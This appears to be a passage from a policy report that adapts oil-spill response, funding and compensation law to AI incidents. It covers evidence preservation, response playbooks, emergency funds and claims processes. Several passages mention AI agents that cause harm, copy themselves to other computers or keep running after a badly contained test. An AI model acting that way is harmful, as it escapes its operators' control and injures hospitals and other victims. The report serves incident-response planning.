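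The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) is a stronger tool for preserving logs. About 80 states belong to it, including the United States, Japan and most of Europe, though not China or Russia. It lets a state investigating a crime ask another to have data preserved quickly, for at least 60 days, while the first prepares a formal request to see the data. The preservation request has to describe the offence and the data, but doesn't have to name a suspect. With some exceptions, the other state cannot refuse on the ground that the act is not a crime under its own law. Each member also runs a 24-hour contact point.

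This is in effect a respond-first rule, because companies save the evidence immediately and courts decide later who may look at it. However, it requires a criminal investigation. Hugging Face reported its break-in to the police, so investigators could have used the rule, but an accident that nobody thinks is a crime would not qualify. A broader United Nations cybercrime convention, which opened for signature in October 2025, also provides for preserving evidence. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

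The European Commission has the strongest power to act on a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, and it can fine a provider that refuses. This power is useful against models that companies sell in Europe, but it would have been much less useful in July 2026 against OpenAI's research model, which caused harm without being released.

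Governments have sometimes acted on foreign machines without asking each owner. In January 2021, police in several countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented to one another. German police then used the network to send infected computers around the world a file that removed Emotet that April. Few people complained, since the file did only one thing, which nearly every owner would have wanted. An AI agent running on a company's legitimate servers would be a much harder case, and a state that broke in to stop it could be accused of an attack.

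### Response bodies and playbooks in late 2026

No international body has the job of coordinating the response to an AI incident the way REMPEC coordinates the response to pollution in the Mediterranean. The existing arrangements are mostly for cybersecurity, though some AI bodies advise and test.

National AI safety and security institutes have the most technical knowledge and an international network, which works mainly on measurement and evaluation. According to The Future Society, governments deliberately gave the institutes no enforcement powers, because companies give them early access to models voluntarily and might stop if the institutes could punish them. Regulators with enforcement powers often lack the expertise to use them, and few formal channels connect regulators to the institutes. Advisers without powers can be useful, as ITOPF is, but only where someone else at the scene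 has the power to act on their advice.

The United States comes closest to having a national playbook. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, after two exercises with companies the previous year. The playbook explains what information to share about an attack on or through an AI system, and how CISA will use that information. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook doesn't put anyone in charge. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a clearing house where companies could exchange warnings about AI threats.

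The European Union has a network of national response teams, a separate group of officials for large cyber crises, and a Cybersecurity Reserve of private firms that governments can call on for help with serious attacks. The Reserve resembles a Tier 3 stockpile and would presumably help in an AI incident that looked like a cyberattack. It is less clear who would respond if an AI system gave thousands of patients the wrong doses.

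Experts at The Future Society's discussion in December 2025 thought most organisations' AI response plans existed only on paper. They said staff had never practised the plans or had forgotten their training, and nobody had tested the lines of communication under pressure. Practising response plans is compulsory and routine in aviation and nuclear power. The experts recommended that governments create emergency powers with explicit thresholds for using them and decide in advance who leads. Participants came from only 12 countries, and no count of untested plans supports their claim, but the Hugging Face break-in seven months later fits it, since OpenAI's staff had signs of trouble in June but no rule on when to escalate them.

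*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) shows the same gap. It surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts on what would most improve AI security. Playbooks for responding to AI incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, while sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from the advice, though playbooks are among the cheaper items on the list.

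Ortega goes further and proposes a government agency that would coordinate emergency containment, examine the model involved and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness afterwards. This would come closer to the American on-scene coordinator than anything now in place. It would still be one country's agency, so a hospital abroad could not count on its help.

### When the harm will not stop until someone finds the source

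The main objection to copying the marine model is that an AI agent, unlike oil, can go on attacking new victims until someone finds the account or computer it runs from. Oil stays where it is until someone collects it, and crews can skim it without knowing whose it is. If the objection is right, responders to an AI incident can't act before attribution, because they need it to stop the harm.

This is partly a misunderstanding of oil spills. Crews can clean a beach without finding the ship, but they have to find a leak to stop it. At Tobago, they had to find the barge, but not its owner. In Israel, they had no leak to stop because the ship was long gone.

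A wrecked ship stays where responders can reach it and can spill only the oil it carries, but an AI agent may have copied itself to other computers and can keep causing harm as long as somebody pays for its computing.

Even so, victims can often protect themselves without the source, as Hugging Face did. Sometimes one person can protect everyone. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware was spreading through hospitals and companies around the world when Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed an unregistered web address in its code and registered it. The malware checked that address and stopped spreading once it got an answer. Governments publicly blamed North Korea months later. Hutchins needed a copy of the program, but he didn't need to know who had released it or where they were.

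The objection is strongest where the harm reaches people through channels they do not control, as with the blog post about Shambaugh. Blocking one route of access also does little to protect the next victim while the agents are still running elsewhere, as they were at OpenAI.

It is best to treat technical tracing as part of the response and fund it from the first day, while leaving the operator's identity and legal liability for later. A responder asking a vendor to find and close an account doesn't need the customer's name. The vendor can act on its own records, keep the name private and preserve the logs for a court.

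Vendors may hesitate to admit that an agent used their model, because doing so invites a lawsuit. American law on oil spills deals with a similar fear. Under the U.S. Code, the person in charge of a ship must report a spill immediately or face up to five years in prison, but prosecutors can't use the report against that person in a criminal case, except for perjury or a false statement. This protection doesn't cover companies or stop civil claims, so an AI version would probably have to be broader to persuade a company's lawyers. Victims would reasonably object to a rule that released a company from liability because it had confessed. A narrower rule could bar only the report itself as evidence and let victims prove the same facts from the logs.

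### How much of the marine model survives

The parts of the oil spill rules that depend on the victim state's own territory carry over to AI incidents almost unchanged. As it does for oil, a state can name an authority, keep a contact point open at night, hold exercises and have specialists available. Most states already have cyber response teams that could take on the work. Duties to warn other states and to report incidents as a bystander would also transfer well, though companies would want a clear description of what they have to report.

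The cost rules need changing, because the helper is likely to be a company and may turn out to have caused the incident. Suppose Mexico asks an American vendor to search its logs for an agent that is attacking Mexican hospitals. Under the logic of the OPRC annex, Mexico would reimburse the vendor. If the search shows that the vendor's own badly contained test caused the attack, Mexico should get the money back. The American exemption from liability also excludes the responsible party, so a responder could rely on it only once everyone knew that it was not responsible. An AI scheme could pay provisionally at agreed rates, as SCOPIC does, and settle up later.

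With a law like the American one, a national coordinator could direct agencies and companies at home but could only make requests of a vendor abroad. The right of intervention does not carry over, because AI incidents have no equivalent of the high seas. The closest substitute is a promise by each state to make its own companies act on a foreign request within hours, on the Intervention Convention's terms of urgency, proportionality and compensation for damage from excessive measures. Since a few countries host most of the leading vendors, promises from those countries would cover a large share of incidents.

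They would not cover an agent that runs on a downloaded model, on a private machine, in a country that ignores the request. The victims would have no vendor to call and no way to take control of the machine, so they could only defend their own systems. A coastal state is in a similar position when oil drifts in from a wreck in waters it may not enter and it can only lay booms.

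## Paying for the response in the first days

A coordinator with full legal powers still needs money on the first day. Salvage firms, forensic investigators and cloud companies usually want to know, before starting work, who will pay them, and the party that caused the harm may be unknown, bankrupt or denying responsibility. The money can come from an insurer, from the affected state's own budget, or from a fund financed in advance.

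### Insurers, treasuries and standing funds

When responders know which ship leaked, its insurer is often the quickest to pay for a spill. The insurer has good reason to pay early, because oil left on a beach does more damage, which it must also cover up to the owner's legal limit. Any ship over 300 gross tons that operates in American waters must hold a certificate showing that someone will pay for a spill. According to *FOSC Funding Information for Oil Spills and Hazardous Materials Releases*, a guide for American spill commanders, owners and their guarantors often keep paying after they reach their legal limit and reclaim the excess later. This doesn't help when nobody can find an insurer, as with the Gulfstream.

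Many companies also have cyber insurance for their own losses, which can pay for investigators regardless of who the attacker is. Small firms and public bodies in poorer countries often have no such policy, and some policies exclude attacks by states.

A government can spend its own money without knowing the source of an incident, but ministers have to find that money in a budget meant for other purposes, which can take days or weeks. The 1992 Fund Convention on oil spills allows its compensation fund to offer credit for preventive measures, though Trinidad and Tobago still paid from its own budget.

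| Source of early money | What responders must know | Typical speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shipowner's insurer | Which ship it was and who insures it | Hours to days | Unknown or uninsured ships |
| The affected state's budget | Nothing about the source | Days to weeks | Poor states, and doubt about repayment |
| A standing fund | That the harm is of a kind the fund covers | Minutes for small sums | Runs down unless someone refills it |

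### How the American oil fund pays on the day of a spill

The best-developed standing fund is the US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays for federal responses to oil spills and for some claims that the polluter does not pay. Congress set up the fund in 1986 but gave it most of its present powers in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska. A Coast Guard office, the National Pollution Funds Center, runs the fund.

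When a spill is reported, the federal on-scene coordinator opens a project through an online system called CANAPS. The coordinator, who for inland spills usually comes from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), enters some basic facts and the amount needed, and the system immediately returns a project number and a spending ceiling. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *CANAPS Summary*, the system can approve up to $500,000 for a Coast Guard coordinator and $50,000 for one from the EPA without involving anyone at the Center. A coordinator who gets no answer within about a minute should phone the Center's duty officer, and one without a computer can ask a colleague to file the request.

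A ceiling is permission to spend, so the coordinator can hire a clean-up contractor that afternoon and the bills can come later. The coordinator keeps a daily count of costs and returns to the system if the work will exceed the ceiling. For larger sums, the coordinator has to talk to the Center. Other agencies that help can be authorised to charge their costs to the project, and a state may ask for up to $250,000 for itself.

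Before releasing emergency money, the Center checks only that there is an actual discharge of oil, or a substantial threat of one, into navigable US waters or onto the adjoining shore, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *About Spill Response Funding*. The Center tries to find the polluters and bill them afterwards, but usually doesn't charge them for discovering the spill and making the first assessment. The fund also pays for laboratory work to identify the oil and its source, which counts as a removal cost.

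### The emergency portion

Most spending from the fund needs an annual act of Congress. The U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* exempts up to $50 million a year for emergency removal work and for starting assessments of damage to nature. Unspent money carries over and remains available if Congress fails to pass a budget, as happened for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

If $50 million is not enough, the Coast Guard can take advances of up to $100 million each from the rest of the fund. It must tell Congress within 30 days how much it took and why, and repay the advance as it recovers money from polluters. Until 2010 the law allowed only one advance, which was not enough for the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. Congress made an exception for that disaster on 15 June 2010, eight weeks after the explosion, and in 2022 it allowed several advances for all spills.

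The Coast Guard has since needed the wider rule. Budget records on OpenOMB's *Oil Spill Recovery* page show advances of $75 million and $45 million in fiscal year 2026, on top of the usual $50 million. With balances from earlier years, that gave the emergency account about $229 million. Automatic federal budget cuts withheld $12.6 million, so a general savings rule can reduce an emergency fund.

### Mystery spills

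In March 2024 an oil sheen appeared off Huntington Beach, California. Over a weekend, crews under a federal coordinator recovered about 85 gallons of oil from the water and removed roughly 1,050 pounds of oily sand and tar balls from the shore. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Unified Command concludes response to sheen offshore of Huntington Beach* (2024) reports that laboratories never definitively identified the source. The oil was fairly fresh crude that resembled local Californian oil rather than imported cargo, but it did not match stored samples from nearby platforms or the usual natural seeps.

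That evidence would have failed the 1992 Fund's class test, since nothing in it pointed to a tanker. The American emergency money is available for any oil that threatens US waters, whether it came from a ship, a pipeline or a factory. The American test is easier to pass on the first day because it depends on what is in the water. A comparable test for AI would be whether critical computer systems are failing, with the part AI played left for later. That test would also cover every serious cyberattack, which is why the lower threshold for response money requires reasonable suspicion that an AI system is involved.

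Another mystery sheen, of about 30 gallons, appeared in Baltimore's inner harbour in June 2026. According to NOAA's *Baltimore Inner Harbor Mystery Sheen* (2026), the suspected source was a foreign training vessel visiting for a gathering of tall ships and military ships. The Coast Guard took over the response on the day it received the report and laid 500 feet of boom, although nobody had confirmed where the oil came from. Waiting for confirmation would have given the oil more time to spread.

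### The fire at Smitty's Supply

The American fund is also useful when the oil's owner is known but doesn't pay. On 22 August 2025 a fire and explosions destroyed most of the Smitty's Supply lubricants plant in Roseland, Louisiana. The fire took two weeks to put out, and oil and chemicals ran through ditches into the Tangipahoa River and travelled about 47 miles downstream.

The EPA spent about $62 million on the clean-up and expected the total to reach around $79 million, according to Lubes'n'Greases' *Smitty's Sued Over Explosion and Pollution Claims*. Smitty's had contributed nothing, citing "financial solvency issues". Spending on this one site already exceeded the $50 million that the emergency portion normally receives in a year.

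Officials had still not been able to determine what started the fire when the federal and state governments sued the company in November, Muller (2025) reports in *EPA lawsuit could extract $1B from Smitty's Supply; money for neighbors uncertain*. The company blamed a boiler manufacturer and a maintenance firm, and sued both. Crews had meanwhile recovered about 11 million gallons of oily waste.

The federal claim could bring penalties of up to $1.8 billion, and a lawyer for an environmental group worried that paying them would leave little money for the neighbours. A fund that expects to recover its costs may therefore compete with the victims for the same assets. Under a consent order with the EPA, the company agreed to secure and clean up its own site, while the trust fund reimburses Louisiana for continued work on the river and nearby ponds.

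An AI company could be in a similar position. A small firm whose agent wrecked a hospital network might be easy to identify but unable to pay for the repairs.

### The balance, the tax and the cap

The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Most of that came from a tax on crude oil and imported petroleum products, which had reached 9 cents a barrel. At that rate, the tax on a large tanker's delivery of two million barrels would have been $180,000.

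Congress has let the oil spill tax lapse three times. It expired at the end of 1994 and did not return until 2006, by which time the fund's balance had fallen to $485 million. It lapsed again for all of 2019. It expired a third time on 31 December 2025, and the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) covers the change for companies that owe the tax. A separate 18-cent tax for cleaning up hazardous waste sites continues. Congress may bring the oil spill tax back, as it has before.

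The fund can still pay for spills after the expiry. It earned $362 million in interest in fiscal 2024, more than its recent annual spending. It also receives fines and repayments from polluters, including $76 million a year until 2031 from a Deepwater Horizon settlement. Interest can cover a fund this large in ordinary years, but building it took decades of taxes and some very large penalties.

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund may spend no more than $1.5 billion on a single incident, including at most $750 million for damage to natural resources. Deepwater Horizon cost BP and the other responsible companies around $67 billion in 2018 dollars, but they paid directly, so those payments did not count toward the cap. If a company with less money caused a similar spill, the fund could reach its cap early in the response.

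The cap also counts money that the fund later recovers. In 2011 GAO, the audit office of Congress, suggested applying it to spending minus recoveries instead. Under the present rule, once the fund has spent $1.5 billion on a spill, it can spend nothing more on that spill, even if the polluter has refunded $1.4 billion. An AI fund that expects refunds would do better to follow GAO's suggestion.

### The American and European cyber funds

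The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund is the nearest American equivalent for computer systems. Congress created it in November 2021 and gave it $20 million a year for five years, ending in fiscal 2026. It lets CISA pay for technical help and make grants to state and local governments and private organisations. The recipients do not always have to repay the money.

Getting the money is much harder than opening an oil spill project. The secretary of homeland security must consult the national cyber director and declare a "significant incident", which requires finding that serious harm to the country has happened or is imminent and that other available resources are probably insufficient. The secretary does not have to know who the attacker is. The declaration lasts up to 120 days and can be renewed. By mid-2025 no secretary had made one, despite the Chinese intrusions into American telephone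 companies that became public in 2024.

This may be partly because CISA's ordinary budget covers much of this work, so the condition about insufficient resources is hard to meet. Declaring a national cyber emergency is also a large political step for a cabinet secretary, and an anxious one may prefer to wait. The oil fund avoids this by letting a duty officer in a port commit $500,000.

The European Union's Cybersecurity Reserve provides specialists instead of cash. The EU pays private firms in advance to be available for incidents in critical sectors, and some associated countries outside the EU can also request their help. The regulation behind the Reserve took effect in February 2025 and requires an answer to each request within 48 hours. That August, the European Commission gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, €36 million to run the Reserve over three years. If governments don't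 need all the prepaid hours for emergencies, they can use the rest for preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences.

The Reserve is too new to have much of a record. It removes one common delay, because the EU has already chosen the firms and agreed the contracts, so a state under attack does not have to run a tender. Trinidad and Tobago might have had salvors at work sooner under a similar arrangement. But €12 million a year would not cover much in a bad year, and the EU chose the firms for their skill with cyberattacks, so few of them have much experience of investigating a misbehaving AI agent.

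### No international fund for states under cyberattack

No standing international fund pays for a state's response to a cyberattack. The World Bank has run a cybersecurity trust fund since 2021, but it supports assessments, training and planning. Eleven governments set up the Tallinn Mechanism in December 2023 to coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine. A year later, the mechanism had received about €200 million in pledges, but it supports Ukraine in a long war and is not open to other countries.

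In April 2022, the Conti ransomware group disabled the tax and customs systems of Costa Rica's finance ministry. The new president declared a national emergency in May. Other governments and companies sent advice and software, but the largest sum, $25 million from the United States, came in March 2023, eleven months after the attack. The money was useful for rebuilding and strengthening defences, but it came too late to pay for work in the first week.

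### The WHO's emergency fund

During the West African Ebola epidemic, WHO had to ask donors for money while the disease was spreading. In 2015 it created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which can release money within 24 hours. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 8 May 2018, WHO released $1 million the same day. In the first weeks of 2020, it drew nearly $9 million from the fund to respond to the new coronavirus, about three months before the World Bank's pandemic bonds paid anything.

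The fund is quick because WHO's own officials decide when to release money, based on their judgement of the risk instead of a count of deaths. Refilling it has been the weak point. WHO set a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions from governments, but donors supplied only about a third of that in the first two years. Money from later appeals was meant to replace what WHO had drawn, but donors mostly gave to particular outbreaks and seldom repaid advances that had already been spent. The long Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo then drained the fund faster than donors refilled it.

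Nobody is liable for an outbreak, so WHO has no one to recover its response costs from. The American oil spill fund is financed by a tax and can also recover its costs from polluters, and it has grown even though Congress has let the tax lapse several times. An AI fund could probably recover more than WHO, since somebody usually runs the agent, but much less than an oil spill fund whose polluters must carry insurance.

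### What an early response costs

Published costs of cyber incidents are the best available guide to the cost of an AI response, because the work is largely the same. After ransomware hit Atlanta in March 2018, the city signed emergency contracts worth about $2.6 million, including $650,000 for a firm to investigate and contain the attack, $600,000 for advice on recovery and $50,000 for crisis communications. The attackers had asked for about $50,000. The city later estimated that the total cost could reach $17 million, in which case the first contracts would be around 15% of it.

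Larger incidents cost far more, mostly because of the services that stop working. Ireland's health service lost most of its computer systems to ransomware in May 2021, and put the cost at about €100 million over that year and the next. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Its owner, UnitedHealth, reported costs of $3.1 billion for the year, including $2.2 billion for the direct response. It notified roughly 190 million people and lent around $9 billion to clinics and hospitals that could not collect their usual payments.

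The average cost was lower, at $4.44 million, in the more ordinary cases covered by IBM's 2025 survey of 600 organisations that had suffered data breaches. Lost business accounted for $1.38 million of this. The remaining $3.06 million went on detecting and investigating the breach ($1.47 million), notifying people ($390,000), and help for customers and other work afterwards ($1.2 million).

An AI incident adds computing to the cost of a response. Hugging Face had the hardware to analyse its own logs, but a smaller victim would have to rent some. The table estimates the cost of a two-week response for a medium-sized public body, using assumed round figures.

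| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 10 people, 12 hours a day for 14 days, at $400 an hour | $672,000 |
| Computing for log analysis | 10 rented servers running for 14 days, at $30 an hour each | $100,800 |
| Replacement services | Temporary systems and extra staff | $1,500,000 |
| Notification | 500,000 people at $1 each | $500,000 |
| Total | | About $2.8 million |

Computing is the smallest expense, even if its price doubles. The figure for replacement services is the least certain, because a town hall can use paper for two weeks but a hospital cannot safely do so for long. A response fund would need to decide early whether to pay for replacements. Leaving them out would halve the cost, but a hospital might then keep an infected system running because it could not afford a replacement.

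### How large a reserve would have to be

Suppose a fund helps with six incidents a year and spends an average of $3 million on each, close to the estimate above, for a total of $18 million a year. Suppose also that it recovers half of this from responsible parties, two years after spending it.

The fund receives no refunds during the first two years and spends $36 million if incidents arrive at the average rate of six a year. But if incidents are independent of one another, there is about a 4% chance of more than 18 in any two-year period. A reserve of $54 million would pay for 18 incidents, so it is a reasonable starting size. The table shows what remains at the end of each year, in millions of dollars, if incidents arrive at the average rate.

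| Refunds and new money | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half refunded after two years, no new money | 54 | 36 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| Half refunded after one year, no new money | 54 | 36 | 27 | 18 | 9 |
| Nothing refunded, no new money | 54 | 36 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Half refunded after two years, $9 million of new money a year | 54 | 45 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

A reserve with no new money runs out after four years. Halving the refund delay makes it last only one year longer, because each year of delay ties up $9 million once, while the half of spending that is never refunded costs another $9 million every year. The share refunded therefore matters more than the speed of refunds. With $9 million of new money a year from any source, the balance settles at $36 million.

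The averages hide the main danger. If one additional incident in the first year costs $25 million, the sum the United States gave Costa Rica, the reserve will have $11 million left at the end of the year and run out about seven months later. AI incidents may also not be independent, because one flaw in a popular model could affect hospitals and banks in a dozen countries in the same week.

The American oil fund caps spending on each incident and keeps a much larger balance behind its emergency account. The cap equals about 16% of the fund's balance at the end of fiscal 2024, and the same share of a $54 million reserve would be about $8.4 million per incident. That would cover the first weeks of a case like Atlanta's but only a small part of Ireland's. For larger incidents, the reserve would need a second source of money, such as a credit line that member governments have agreed to in advance.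 Otherwise its managers would have to ask for money in the middle of the emergency, as WHO did before 2015.

The reserve is not very expensive. Congress gave the US Cyber Response and Recovery Fund almost twice as much over five years. That fund's record suggests the rules for releasing money matter at least as much as the amount. An AI fund could copy the Coast Guard's approach and let a national response team open a project of up to $500,000 on its own judgement, but require a call to a duty officer for larger sums. Writing off ten false alarms a year at an average of $100,000 each would cost the fund $1 million.

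## Paying victims and recovering the money

Once responders have stopped the harm, the people who lost money still have to show what they lost and why. A fisherman may have missed a season, or a clinic may have gone a month without its booking system. The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of oil spills, have judged such claims since 1978 and had paid £823 million by the end of 2025.

### How the 1992 Fund judges a claim

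The IOPC Funds' *Claims Manual* (2019) applies the same general tests to a government's clean-up bill and a fisherman's lost income:

- The claimant actually incurred the expense, loss or damage.
- Any expense paid for measures that were reasonable and justifiable.
- Contamination from the spill caused the loss. The Fund pays only for the part it caused.
- The link between the contamination and the loss is reasonably close.
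- The loss is economic, and the claimant can put a figure on it.
- Documents or other evidence support the amount.

None of these tests concerns fault. The test of whether a measure is reasonable matters most to responders. The Fund's experts judge a measure on the facts available when somebody decided to take it, so work that failed can still qualify. Work that was bound to fail does not qualify, and the manual gives the example of laying booms in fast-flowing water without regard to the current. A government's decision to do the work does not make it reasonable. The Fund will usually pay for thorough cleaning of a holiday beach just before the season, but rarely for scrubbing a remote rocky shore that the waves will clean anyway.

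A large part of a government's bill depends on accounting rules. It can claim a share of its permanent staff's salaries for the days they worked on the spill, but not remote overheads. If it bought equipment for the spill, the experts deduct what the equipment is still worth afterwards. If it used equipment from its own stockpile, it can claim a daily rate that recovers the cost over the equipment's working life. The Fund pays for repairs but not for improvements. That last rule would be a problem for a hospital rebuilding its servers after an AI incident, because it makes little sense to restore a ten-year-old system to its former condition.

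The close-link test mostly affects people whose property the oil never touched. A fisherman with clean nets can claim if oil closed his usual waters and he could not fish elsewhere, and so can a hotel beside a polluted beach. The experts consider how near the business was to the oil, how much it depended on the affected coast, whether it had other customers or suppliers, and whether it was part of the local economy. For damage to nature, the Fund pays the cost of reasonable restoration work, but not a sum derived from a theoretical model. It never pays punitive damages.

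### Claims offices, early payments and deadlines

After a large spill, the Fund and the ship's insurer often open a joint claims office nearby. Its staff help people file claims, but the Fund and the insurer decide them. The small tankers Princess Empress and Terranova sank in the Philippines in 2023 and 2024, and the claims offices for the two spills each collected more than 40,000 claims. Staff for the Terranova spill travelled between fishing communities to collect them.

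Handling that many small claims can be fairly cheap. By the end of 2025, the 1992 Fund had spent £2.5 million on processing the Princess Empress claims, about £62 for each one registered, and had paid £25.4 million in compensation. The insurer also had its own costs. For the Prestige, a tanker that sank off Spain in 2002, the Fund had spent £24.9 million on claims and lawsuits and had paid £106.6 million in compensation. Litigation probably explains much of the difference.

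The Fund aims to acknowledge a claim within a month and give an initial view within six months, which may only be a request for more documents. It can make a provisional payment to someone in financial hardship. Its member states can approve a fast track for small claims, in which experts confirm that the loss happened and that the spill clearly caused it, then make an offer. A claimant who prefers a full assessment can wait for one.

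People without records do badly under any of these procedures. In December 2007 a drifting crane barge hit the tanker Hebei Spirit off South Korea, and about 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped. By September 2011, according to the IOPC Funds (2011), experts had assessed 18,030 claims and rejected 14,517, mainly because the claimants lacked documents or evidence of a loss. The Fund tried using a standard method to estimate losses for small businesses outside fishing that could not prove theirs. The Korean government also offered a loan to anyone who had waited six months without an offer of compensation, and by June 2011 it had made 21,282 loans averaging about £1,400.

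Besides the three-year deadline that sent Israel's claimants to court, there is a final deadline six years after the incident, which people can miss because they think their claims are already protected. After the tanker Bow Jubail leaked fuel in Rotterdam in June 2018, some claimants only notified the Fund of their claims. They should have sued by 23 June 2024 to protect their rights, according to the International Spill Control Organization's *Summary of the IOPC Funds Governing bodies meetings* (2025). An AI fund might need a longer final deadline, since criminals may not use stolen medical records until years after the theft.

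### When the claims exceed the limit

The 1992 Fund can pay only up to its limit for each spill, including the shipowner's share. If the accepted claims come to more, every claimant receives the same fraction:

**Payment level = limit ÷ total accepted claims**

Nobody knows the total value of the claims until years after the first claimants need money. If the Fund underestimates it, it overpays the early claimants and runs short for the later ones. The Fund therefore starts by paying a cautious percentage of each claim and raises it as the total becomes clearer. After the tanker Erika sank off Brittany in 1999, the Fund eventually raised payments from 80% to 100%, as Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims* reports.

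The Prestige spilled about 63,200 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which reached Spain, France and Portugal. Compensation was limited to €171.5 million, of which the shipowner's share was €22.8 million (IOPC Funds, 2016). In February 2004 the three governments put the damage at about €1,020 million. The limit was 16.8% of that total, and the Fund kept its payments at 15% of each accepted loss (IOPC Funds, *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund*, 2004). A fisherman with an accepted loss of €10,000 would have received €1,500 from the Fund.

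Spain got more money early by providing a repayment guarantee. The Fund's first payment was €16.05 million, 15% of about €107 million. In October 2003 its member states agreed to raise this to 15% of the full claim Spain had submitted, before the experts had finished checking it, on condition that a financial institution other than the Spanish state provided the guarantee (IOPC Funds 2003). This added €41.5 million. By September 2005 Spain had claimed €662.5 million and received €57.6 million (IOPC Funds 2005).

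The Hebei Spirit case shows how much the answer depends on which total the Fund uses. The limit there was 321.6 billion won.

| Total used | Billion won | Payment level it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed in court by 2011 | 4,017 | 8% |
| Losses the court accepted in January 2013 | 738 | 44% |
| The same, leaving out government claims | 520.6 | 62% |

The Fund set the level at 35% in 2008, which implies it expected about 919 billion won of valid claims. That was much closer to the court's figure than the total claimed was, so an AI fund would do better to rely on its own experts' estimate than on the total claimed. The level was 50% by 2016 (IOPC Funds, 2016). The final payments came twelve years after the spill, when TradeWinds put the compensation at 432.9 billion won.

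South Korea did not belong to the Supplementary Fund in 2007. If it had, the limit would have been nearly 1,190 billion won, enough to pay in full every loss the court accepted. The same limit would cover only roughly a tenth of the losses from a cyber incident on the scale of NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage.

### Governments that claim last

A government can increase the share of losses paid to other claimants by leaving its own claims until last. Britain did this after the tanker Sea Empress ran aground in Wales in February 1996. At first the Fund's member states decided to pay nothing until the likely total of claims was clearer. Meanwhile, the ship's insurer paid people in hardship under an agreement brokered by the government, a minister told Parliament (Hansard 1996). The government then agreed to have its clean-up claim paid last, and in October 1997 the Fund agreed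 to pay claimants their proven losses in full (Hansard 1997).

A South Korean law of March 2008 let the state pay oil spill victims whatever part of their assessed loss the insurer and the international oil pollution fund had left unpaid, as Fujita (2018) explains. The state later paid victims in full and reclaimed half from the fund. It also ranked many of its own claims behind those of other victims, and the court valued those state claims at 217.9 billion won, according to the IOPC Funds (2014). France also said it would cover the unpaid part of its victims' losses from the Prestige oil spill.

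Such arrangements pay victims their full assessed loss and leave the state to bear the shortfall. They suit a country with money to spare, but in a small state the largest claim may be for the government's own response costs, and letting victims be paid first could leave the government unable to pay for the next emergency.

The way a government labels early payments can also affect whether it recovers the money. South Korea gave affected residents 117.2 billion won as donations, so it could not reclaim the money as compensation under the Fund Convention. A government that wants its money back should call the payment an advance and record which loss it covers.

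### Making a presumed polluter pay first

After an oil spill, the United States makes the likely polluter run the claims process. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, the government designates the source of the spill where it can and notifies the responsible party, usually the owner or operator of the ship or facility. That party has five days to deny the designation. If it doesn't, it must start advertising within 15 days how people can file claims.

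Victims must normally claim from this party first. If it rejects a claim or fails to settle it within 90 days, the victim can sue or turn to the federal oil fund. The company must also offer interim payments for short-term losses, and victims who accept one can still claim the rest later. Even if the company blames someone else entirely, it must pay first and then seek the money from that person. If it proves a complete defence, or pays more than its legal limit, it can ask the fund for a refund.

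The largest test came on 20 April 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The Coast Guard designated BP as a responsible party about a week later. BP gave up its statutory cap on liability, then $75 million on top of clean-up costs, and promised $20 billion for claims. By late August it had paid claimants about $400 million. An outside administrator, Kenneth Feinberg, then took over through the Gulf Coast Claims Facility, which had paid about $6.2 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses by early 2012.

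Meanwhile, the argument over blame continued. In 2011 BP collected about $5.3 billion in settlements from two partners in the well and the maker of a key safety device. A federal judge did not divide the fault until September 2014, when he assigned 67% to BP, 30% to the rig's owner, Transocean, and 3% to the contractor Halliburton. Victims would have gone more than four years without money if they had waited for that ruling.

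People complained about the process, which the polluter financed. BP was paying Feinberg's firm, and in February 2011 a judge ordered him to stop describing himself as independent of the company. An audit later found that the facility had wrongly refused or underpaid about 7,300 claimants, who received another $64 million. Many people also gave up the right to sue in return for a quick final payment of $5,000, or $25,000 for a business. Someone with no income that month might well accept too little.

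### What the payer takes over from the victim

Recourse is the payer's right to reclaim the money from whoever was responsible. When the 1992 Fund compensates a victim, it takes over that person's legal rights against the shipowner, the insurer and others who may be at fault. Those rights remain subject to the same limits, including deadlines, legal defences and caps on liability.

In October 2012, two weeks before the tenth anniversary of the Prestige's sinking, the Fund sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the ship's condition. A court in Bordeaux ruled in February 2025 that the Fund had sued too late because the six-year limit in the Civil Liability Convention applied, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2025). The Fund has appealed, arguing that the convention does not govern claims against such third parties and that French law allowed it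 ten years, as the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025) reports.

A shipowner loses its liability cap if it is proven to have caused damage deliberately or with knowing recklessness, which can greatly increase what it owes. Spain's Supreme Court decided in January 2016 that the Prestige's owner could not limit its liability, and held the insurer liable up to the policy's limit of $1 billion. In December 2018 the court set the damages at €1,439 million, as Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023) recounts. That was 63 times the cap. The insurer has spent years resisting enforcement in the English courts.

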